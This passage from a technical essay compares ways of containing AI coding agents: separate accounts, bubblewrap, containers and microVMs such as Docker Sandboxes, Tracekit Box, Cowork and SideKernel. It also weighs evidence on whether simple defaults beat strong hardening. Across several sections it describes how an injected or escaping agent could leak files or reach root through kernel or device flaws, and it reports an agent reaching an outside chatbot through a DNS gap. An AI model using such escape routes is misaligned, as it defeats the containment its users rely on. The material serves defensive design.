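Fixes again arrived at different speeds. According to Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026), corrected kernels came out on 4 July, two days before the disclosure, but the Talos distribution had no image with the fix when Cozystack wrote. A week after the corrected kernels came out, Ubuntu's fixes were still pending for every release, and Arnold advised administrators to turn off nested virtual machines in the meantime.

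An agent that isn't in a virtual machine could also use Januscape if its account is allowed to start one. On Ubuntu, only root and members of the `kvm` group have that right by default, so alice should keep `agent` out of both the `kvm` and `docker` groups.

If the flaw is in the monitor's device code instead of the kernel, the intruder gets only the rights of the monitor process. Firecracker comes with a helper called the jailer, which starts the monitor under an unprivileged UID with a restricted view of the disk. The separate UID then protects the host from the monitor in the same way that it protects alice from `agent`. The first version of Ghosh's Tracekit Box runs Firecracker without the jailer.

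### Docker Sandboxes and Tracekit Box

The experimental version of Docker Sandboxes, described in Docker's *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* (2025), ran agents as containers inside the single virtual machine that Docker Desktop uses. Docker planned to give agents dedicated microVMs, partly for stronger isolation and partly so that agents could safely run containers themselves. It rejected sandboxes such as Seatbelt because they cover only the agent's process, so the agent has to keep asking for access to the host for packages and other tools, and each request interrupts the developer.

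Docker's current product runs each agent in its own microVM. The agent can see the project directory but not neighboring directories or alice's SSH keys. Docker starts Claude Code with its permission prompts off, reasoning that the sandbox will contain it.

The model provider's key stays in the host's keychain. The agent holds only a placeholder, as with masking in Claude Code's own sandbox, and a proxy on the host adds the real key to requests for domains the developer has approved. An agent following the phishing prompt from Anthropic's exercise would find no Amazon credentials to read, unless alice kept them in the project.

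On first use, the developer chooses whether to allow all network traffic, none, or only common development sites, which is the option Docker's guide recommends. If the agent tries another site, the request waits until the developer approves it from outside the sandbox. Each approval covers one site for one sandbox. But the common sites include code hosts, so project files could still leave through an approved site, as files did in the Cowork case.

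The agent also edits the real project directory, so alice may later run harmful code that it has put there. Tracekit Box instead gives the microVM a copy of the project without the `.git` directory or credential files such as `.env`. The agent's changes come back as a patch, and a separate program on the host has to approve each changed file before Tracekit Box writes it to the real project. Alice doesn't see edits as they happen, but the agent can't plant a Git hook in her repository. The approving program still has to detect bad changes, and Ghosh doesn't claim that it can determine whether the code is correct or harmless.

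Tracekit Box has no virtual network card either. All outside traffic goes through a proxy on the host, which also handles DNS lookups, so the guest can't use them to send secrets out. Ghosh cites a September 2026 case in which OpenAI reported that a research agent had reached an outside chatbot through that kind of gap.

A separate UID is also useful when the agent runs in a microVM. The approving program signs a record of every decision with a key that the agent can't reach, but another process on the host with the same UID could. Ghosh therefore recommends running the program under its own user account for stronger assurance.

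### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Cowork's users mostly aren't programmers, and Anthropic didn't think they should have to judge shell commands, so it wanted a boundary that was always on. In the first version, the whole agent ran in a virtual machine built on Apple's or Microsoft's virtualisation software. It ran as an ordinary Linux user and could reach only the folder the user had chosen and a Claude settings folder. The user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain.

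Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in this design. The host enforces two of them, which would still hold if the agent became root in the guest. The guest enforces the other four, which Anthropic deliberately kept simple.

The user can also choose among three settings for what the agent may do in a shared folder, one of which lets it read and write files but not delete them. This would have prevented accidents like the loss of Guillemot's 700 GB, although an agent could still overwrite a file with something useless. Cowork has to resolve symbolic links before it checks whether a path is allowed, because otherwise the agent could use a link inside the folder to reach files outside it.

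Running everything inside the virtual machine proved fragile. If it failed to start, the agent couldn't start either, so Cowork was unusable and Claude couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop, the part of the harness that exchanges messages with the model, onto the host. Code that Claude writes still runs in the virtual machine.

Anthropic describes the effect on security as minimal, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network available to that code. This is reasonable as long as the loop has no serious bugs. But the loop now runs outside the virtual machine. Claude Code's harness was also outside its boundary when it ran hooks before the trust prompt. In Cowork's original design, the virtual machine would have contained a similar mistake.

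Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. They had been hard to audit there and tended to break when the virtual machine was updated, and some needed to connect to a database or another program on the host. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs and leaves administrators to decide which ones to allow.

The isolation also kept out the customers' own security software. Many companies install endpoint detection and response tools, which watch each computer for suspicious activity. These tools show Cowork's virtual machine as a single process, without showing which programs run or which files they open inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't live monitoring. An agent under its own account is much easier to watch, because its processes appear in the host's ordinary process list under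 UID 1001, so a security team can tell them apart from alice's.

### SideKernel's comparison

SideKernel is a microVM sandbox for macOS that Prasakis built at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Typing `sclaude` in a project directory starts Claude Code in a fresh microVM with that directory shared. A proxy on the host supplies Claude's credentials, as in Docker Sandboxes.

Prasakis compared SideKernel with four similar products on 23 tests, which he based on difficulties that sandbox users reported in a survey. A product passed a test if it had a documented, built-in way to do the task.

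| Sandbox | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5) | Set-up (9) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

In all five products, files that the agent creates in the shared directory belong to the user on the host, so alice wouldn't need a shared group or an id-mapped mount. None of the five notified programs in the sandbox when the user changed a file on the host, so a development server may not rebuild when alice edits a file there. Only SideKernel let users paste images into Claude and copy text out.

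SideKernel was weaker on network control. It can block everything except Anthropic's service, but unlike the other four, it can't allow a chosen list of other sites. It also automatically exposes on the Mac any port that a program opens in the sandbox. Prasakis accepts the risk that a malicious agent could offer a harmful service that way.

These results are weak evidence about security. Every test counts equally, so pasting an image counts as much as blocking the network. The tests also favour SideKernel because Prasakis built it around the same survey and scored the tests himself, though he fixed the criteria beforehand. Nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security. Prasakis included only microVM sandboxes for the Mac, so Claude Code's built-in sandbox and a separate user account have no scores.

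A Linux microVM also can't replace a Mac for every project. SideKernel, for example, is unsuitable for testing native Mac applications. SandVault's developer had trouble with Apple's build tools but could run them.

### Separate accounts inside one microVM

A microVM protects the host from the agents inside it but doesn't protect those agents from each other. Vercel's *Run isolated AI agents in one sandbox* describes how to separate them with ordinary Linux accounts. A program using the service can create a user for each agent, and each user gets a private home directory that the others can't list, read or change.

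In Vercel's example, a researcher agent, a coder agent and a reviewer agent work in one sandbox. They share a directory through a group and the setgid bit, as in alice's `/srv/app`. The reviewer can read the specification the researcher puts there, but gets "permission denied" if it tries to read the code in the coder's home directory. The application that controls the sandbox belongs to the group that owns each home directory, so it can normally read every agent's files.

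Accounts inside a microVM have the same weaknesses as elsewhere. If one agent becomes root in the guest, it can read all the others' files. Taking an agent out of a group affects only new commands, because a running process keeps its groups until it exits. The controlling program therefore has to restart long-running processes. But the microVM still protects the host if an agent gets past its account's restrictions. Adding a second account also takes almost no resources, whereas a second microVM needs its own memory and has to boot.

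Alice can combine the methods on her own machine in a similar way. She could give each client's project its own microVM and use separate accounts within it for agents that should not share secrets.

The table below compares the four boundaries, assuming that the whole harness runs inside the boundary, that alice shares only the project and the necessary tools, and that she keeps the kernel up to date. None of the four protects her from harmful code in the project if she later runs it from her own account.

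| Boundary | Accident | Injected text | Agent seeking a way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account | Damage limited to the project, the agent's own files and anything open to everyone | Can't read alice's closed home; can send out the project and world-readable files unless a firewall blocks it | Can try setuid programs, system services and most of the kernel |
| Bubblewrap | Damage limited to writable directories | Can't see unlisted files; can leak the rest if it has a network route | Setuid programs give it no new rights, but much of the kernel is within reach, and an escape yields alice's own rights |
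| Container | As with bubblewrap, and alice can replace damaged software from the image | Can't see unmounted files; can leak the project and any token in the container | One suitable kernel flaw may be enough; with the Docker socket mounted, it needs none |
| MicroVM | Damage limited to the shared project and a disposable guest | Can't see unshared files; can leak the project through any permitted site | Needs a flaw in the virtual devices, the monitor or KVM, sometimes after becoming root in the guest |

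## Whether simple defaults protect better than elaborate hardening

A microVM is a stronger boundary than a separate account, provided that alice uses it every time and shares only the right directories. But if she would use an account more often, or make fewer mistakes in setting one up, the weaker boundary might protect her better. The argument for simple boundaries has four premises:

1. A boundary protects only while it is on.
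2. People leave a boundary on if it takes little effort and breaks little.
3. People notice mistakes in rules that they can state.
4. Less new code brings fewer new flaws.

*Run the agent. Keep your files*, from jai, says, "If containment isn't easier than YOLO mode, nobody will bother." YOLO mode is slang for running an agent without permission checks.

Almost by definition, a boundary protects only while it is on, though people can be wrong about whether theirs is. The other premises depend on how people and programs behave, and older systems provide some evidence about each.

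### The principles of 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists eight principles for designing protection, three of which support the argument for simple boundaries.

Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. Unlike ordinary bugs, errors that let someone open a forbidden file usually don't show up when people use a program, because honest users rarely try to open such files. Somebody has to find these errors by inspecting the code line by line, which is practical only if there isn't much code.

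Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless a rule grants it, so a forgotten rule breaks a program instead of exposing a file. Alice's home directory with mode 750 follows this principle, but a list of `.env` files to hide from the agent does not, because any file missing from the list stays exposed.

Psychological acceptability means making protection so easy to use that people apply it routinely and correctly. Saltzer and Schroeder added that people make errors when they have to translate their idea of what they are protecting into a very different language.

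Another principle on the list, least common mechanism, favours the microVM. It means sharing as little as possible between users, because anything they share might carry information from one to the other. A microVM shares far less with its host than the agent's account shares with alice's. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and they don't determine which boundary alice should choose.

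### Two unpopular defaults that stayed on

SELinux, a Linux security system that originated at the US National Security Agency, labels programs and files and enforces detailed rules about which programs may use which files. It has a reputation as something administrators switch off. Ctrl.blog's *SELinux is unmanageable; just turn it off* describes how that can happen. An administrator runs a tool that generates new rules to make an error go away, and installs them without being able to tell what they allow. Six months later a system update conflicts with those rules, and the administrator no longer knows what they changed or how to remove the rules.

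Fedora, a Linux distribution, turned SELinux on by default. *SElinux on upgraded machines* (Anderson, 2008) quotes totals for December 2008 from hardware reports that Fedora users chose to send. Of about 175,000 machines, 85.5% had SELinux enabled and 75.7% were enforcing its rules. SELinux appeared as disabled on 9.9%, and another 3.1% were in a mode that logs violations without blocking them.

These figures are less reliable than they look. In February of the same year, SELinux's share in the raw count was only 46.7%, and a participant on a Fedora mailing list suggested that more people disliked it than liked it. Morris, in *SELinux smolt stats*, replied that the share was 94% among machines running Fedora 8, which had reported the setting all along, but added that he wasn't sure what the numbers meant. Kreuter (2008), in *SELinux smolt stats*, warned that the sample was not unbiased.

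Still, SELinux remained enabled on most of the reporting machines despite being elaborate and widely disliked, probably partly because it seldom affected their users. Schreuders, McGill and Payne (2011), in *Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications*, explain that its usual configuration locked down system services and left most of a user's own programs unconfined. A boundary for a coding agent can't be as unobtrusive, because it has to restrict the same compilers, shells and package managers that the developer uses.

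Windows Vista's User Account Control (UAC) interrupted people much more. It ran an administrator's programs with ordinary rights and asked for approval before any of them changed the system. Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008), which used data from 9 million sessions in late 2007, found that UAC was on in 88% of consumer sessions, up from 84%. It was a response to a magazine editor's claim that most users turned UAC off within moments. UAC stayed on partly because the setting to turn it off was hard to find, as Microsoft's Ben Fathi later admitted.

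But UAC's prompts did little good. Fathi reports in *User Account Control* that consumers with administrator rights approved 89% of them, and 91% after Vista's first service pack. Anthropic later measured similar approval rates in Claude Code. In one laboratory study of UAC, only 13% of participants could explain specifically why they had seen a prompt.

Restricting programs' rights by default worked better because it pressured developers to change their software. Much Windows software had required administrator rights that it didn't need. By August 2008, the number of applications and tasks that triggered a permission prompt had fallen from 775,312 to 168,149. Few developers would have rewritten their programs for a restriction that most of their customers never turned on.

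Windows had offered accounts without administrator rights for years before Vista. Yet Fathi reports that, outside companies and homes with parental controls, 75% of machines had a single account with full administrator rights. Microsoft restricted those users' programs by changing what the default account did, rather than persuading them to create a second one. On Linux, alice has to create her agent's account herself, so the evidence that people keep defaults doesn't apply to that account.

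### Who sandboxes a coding agent

Prasakis surveyed 80 people before building SideKernel. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 (38.2%) were running them in some kind of isolation, seven (10.3%) had stopped doing so, and 35 (51.5%) never had. He asked those 35 why, and they could choose more than one reason.

| Reason for never using a sandbox | Share of the 35 |
|---|---|
| Had never considered it | 60.0% |
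| Knew of no good options | 31.4% |
| Benefit not worth the effort | 25.7% |
| The agent's built-in sandbox is sufficient | 20.0% |
| Looked into it, but it seemed too difficult | 11.4% |

Developers who have never thought about sandboxing won't look for an easier sandbox, but one that is on by default would protect them. Effort was not their main obstacle. It mattered more to the seven developers who had tried a sandbox and given it up, six of whom said the benefit wasn't worth the effort.

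The current users also didn't favour weak boundaries. Twelve of the 26 used Docker Sandboxes, nine a full virtual machine, and seven Nono, a tool built on the kernel's access restrictions. Two kept a separate computer for the agent. At most one person mentioned a separate user account. Nine of the 26 said they had no significant difficulties.

The 33 current and former users most often complained about setting everything up from scratch and getting network ports to work, with eight mentions each. Seven found it hard or slow to share files. A separate account largely avoids port trouble because both accounts use the same localhost, but it has the other two problems.

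Prasakis treats these results as anecdotal. He recruited respondents through his professional contacts, a start-up community in Zurich, and forums and chat channels at Georgia Tech, and a third of the agent users worked in security. He thinks sandbox use among developers in general is probably significantly lower than 38.2%. However, the figure for people who had never used a sandbox may be too high. Seven of them said their agent's built-in sandboxing was enough, so some may have had it switched on without counting it as sandbox use.

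### Mistakes in rules

The best evidence on whether people can write security rules correctly comes from an experiment by Schreuders and colleagues. They asked 39 people, many of them computing students or members of a Linux user group, to confine the Opera web browser and a Tetris game that the researchers had modified to behave like a Trojan horse, a harmful program disguised as a useful one.

Each participant used three systems. SELinux required them to use command-line tools and edit files by hand. With AppArmor, participants ran the program and then allowed or denied each thing it had tried to do. With FBAC-LSM, the researchers' own system, they chose a description such as "Web Browser" or "Game", and the software supplied most of the detailed rules.

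| Result for Opera | SELinux | AppArmor | FBAC-LSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants with an enforced policy | 7 of 31 (23%) | 25 of 38 (66%) | 35 of 39 (90%) |
| Enforced policies that let Opera run | 3 of 7 (43%) | 14 of 25 (56%) | 34 of 35 (97%) |
| Participants with both | 10% | 37% | 87% |

Another ten AppArmor users had written a policy for Opera but got no protection from it because they had left it in a mode that doesn't enforce anything, most likely without knowing it.

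Participants did poorly at reviewing the game's behaviour. Of those who produced an enforced AppArmor policy, 74% let the game open the file that holds the system's password hashes, and 68% gave it unrestricted network access. Those who noticed nothing suspicious included security professionals and Linux administrators. Some participants clicked "Allow" as fast as they could.

Letting the game open the password file was the participants' most dangerous mistake, but on a normal Linux machine it would have had no effect. Default file permissions, which nobody has to write, close that file to ordinary accounts, and the researchers had deliberately loosened them for the test. The defaults would not have protected the Firefox directory, which could contain saved passwords and which 58% of participants opened to the game, because the game ran under the user's own account. A separate account with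 no access to the user's home directory would have protected that directory too.

The experiment also measured how often tighter rules stopped a program from working. Among the 23 people who confined Opera with both AppArmor and FBAC-LSM, the AppArmor policies left an average of 4.7 sensitive resources open, against 7.8 for FBAC-LSM. But only 57% of those AppArmor policies let Opera work, compared with 96% for FBAC-LSM. Schreuders and colleagues expect people to switch off a policy that breaks their programs, but the experiment ended before participants could do so.

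The researchers were testing their own system against its competitors, although they didn't tell the participants that. The SELinux results are also less reliable because the analysis leaves out seven virtual machines that wouldn't start afterwards, apparently due to rules that participants had written. Each description in FBAC-LSM stands for a hierarchy of detailed rules, so its success is evidence for rules that people can state, but not for a simple underlying mechanism.

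*Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2010) found that more complex firewall rule sets contained more errors, as did Wool's smaller survey in 2004. He checked more than 80 rule sets for 36 kinds of error, according to his *How to Determine Your Firewall Rule Set Complexity*. Some of the correlation is unsurprising, because a longer list has more places for a mistake. The companies in the sample used software that analyses firewalls, so they may not be typical. Still, the result favours three firewall rules for the agent's UID over a long list of exceptions.

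Sandboxing with seccomp is difficult even for experienced developers. In *Playing in the Sandbox*, Alhindi and Hallett (2025) asked seven developers who knew seccomp well to sandbox an application with it. Each approached the task differently and arrived at a different solution.

A separate account does well on this premise in one respect. "The agent can't read my home directory" is a rule alice can state, and she can test it with one command:

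```
sudo -u agent ls /home/alice
```

If the test returns "Permission denied", the directory is closed. But the test doesn't check for membership of the `docker` group, passwords in world-readable files, or a service that carries out requests from any account. The rule is simple because it omits these risks. Even the permission modes can be set incorrectly, as they were in McCanna's first recipe.

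### Tested parts and new code

Anthropic concluded from its own products that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself," which supports the premise about new code. The hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), seccomp and gVisor had all been dependable, but Cowork's custom proxy failed.

The lesson favors well-tested components, whether or not they are simple. Hypervisors and gVisor are both complicated, but in Anthropic's view they held up because capable attackers had been testing them for years. Unix accounts have been tested for even longer, so the lesson supports using them, but it also supports using a microVM built on an established hypervisor.

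Old software can also have serious undiscovered flaws. `pkexec` had one for more than 12 years, and researchers found many old flaws in the Linux kernel in 2026. When Anthropic calls a component dependable, it means it knows of no failure in its own products, and its account covers only a few incidents.

Cowork's proxy did a job that none of the standard components did. If Anthropic had left it out and allowed all network traffic, an attacker could have stolen the files just as easily. Anthropic closed the gap with another custom proxy. The practical advice is therefore to write as little new security code as the job allows and to review that code most carefully.

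Using less of a vendor's code can also mean writing more rules oneself. McCanna describes this trade-off in comparing his own bubblewrap command with Anthropic's sandbox runtime. He doesn't have to trust Anthropic's wrapper, proxy or updates, but he might misconfigure his command in a subtle way, and nobody else is watching for new ways to bypass it.

OpenAI's experience with Codex on Windows counts directly against preferring simplicity. Wiesen concedes that the finished sandbox is not particularly simple, but writes that "each piece of complexity was added out of necessity". The sandbox replaced two much simpler options, constant approvals and full access, both of which he considered poor.

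How much complexity is necessary depends on the goals, however. OpenAI could have left out the step that opens the user's profile to the sandbox accounts if it hadn't wanted Codex to read almost everything the user could. Some users also reported damaged permissions, which suggests that the complexity didn't always stay hidden.

### An example with invented numbers

The share of incidents that a boundary prevents is the share that happen while it is on, multiplied by the share of those that it stops. Nobody has measured these quantities for coding agents, so all the percentages in this table are invented.

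| | Simple boundary | Stronger boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents stopped while on | 70% | 95% |
| Incidents that happen while it is on | 80% | 40% |
| Incidents prevented | 56% | 38% |

With these numbers, the simple boundary prevents more harm even though it is much weaker. The stronger one prevents more only when its use exceeds about 59% (56 ÷ 95). The survey's 38.2% can't be used for the stronger boundary because it covers sandboxes of every strength.

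The use rate should be the share of incidents that arise while the boundary is on, not the share of hours, because people may turn it off for their riskiest work. Suppose the simple boundary prevents 70% of incidents when it is on, and alice keeps it on for 80% of her sessions but turns it off whenever the agent needs to deploy software or repair her system. If half of all incidents arise in the sessions without it, the boundary prevents only 35% of the total, compared with the 56% that her 80% use would suggest.

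Developers who rely on a boundary also tend to turn off permission prompts, but they probably lose little protection by doing so. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, about 86 of every 100 dangerous commands would run if prompts were the only protection, while 30 would do damage if a boundary stopped 70% and there were no prompts.

The percentages describe a population of developers, so they are most useful to a company choosing a default for its customers. Alice only needs to know her own habits. If she is sure to use a microVM every time, other people's reluctance to use one is no reason for her to choose something weaker.

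### When the stronger boundary is the better choice

A stronger boundary is not always harder to use, contrary to the example's assumption. In Cowork and SideKernel, a virtual machine is the easy choice. The drawback of such a default is that everyone depends on it, as Cowork's users found when its virtual machine failed to start.

Separate accounts are not especially easy to use. McCanna gave his up within a week because he expected constant trouble with file permissions. In *Application Sandboxing for Linux Desktops* (2022), Brodschelm and Gelderie tried to hide that trouble from users. Their design gives each application its own UID, uses groups to control which files the application can open, and starts it through bubblewrap. They believe people are unlikely to accept a security measure that changes how they work, so the design includes ready-made profiles and can be configured without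 administrator rights.

Brodschelm and Gelderie's design works best for programs that people start from a desktop menu. Command-line tools are hard to wrap, and the researchers found it very difficult to restrict a terminal meaningfully because people use terminals for almost anything. Developers normally run coding agents in a terminal. jai can set up much of what a separate account needs with one command, but someone still has to install it and choose the right mode.

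Counting incidents also gives a deleted build directory the same weight as a stolen production key. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 incidents would occur without a boundary. Of these, 990 set work back by one day each and 10 by 1,000 days each, for a total of 10,990 days. The simple boundary has 80% adoption and, where used, stops 70% of the minor incidents but none of the severe ones. It prevents about 554 incidents and saves about 554 days. The stronger boundary has 40% adoption and, where used, stops 95% of both kinds. It prevents 380 incidents but saves about 4,176 days.

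A separate account resembles the simple boundary in that example only if it prevents the severe losses that are likely. Closing the developer's home directory to the agent can prevent theft of cloud credentials, but the account can't contain an agent that becomes root through a kernel flaw. A developer who can't tolerate that risk should use a microVM even if most colleagues would find it too much trouble.

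A company or team can use different boundaries for different people. With the percentages from the first example, suppose the stronger boundary covers 40% of incidents, the simple one covers another 40%, and the remaining 20% happen with no boundary on. Together they prevent 38% plus 28%, or 66%, of incidents, more than either would alone. Alice could also combine boundaries in her own work, running the agent under its own account every day and moving to a microVM for code she doesn't trust.
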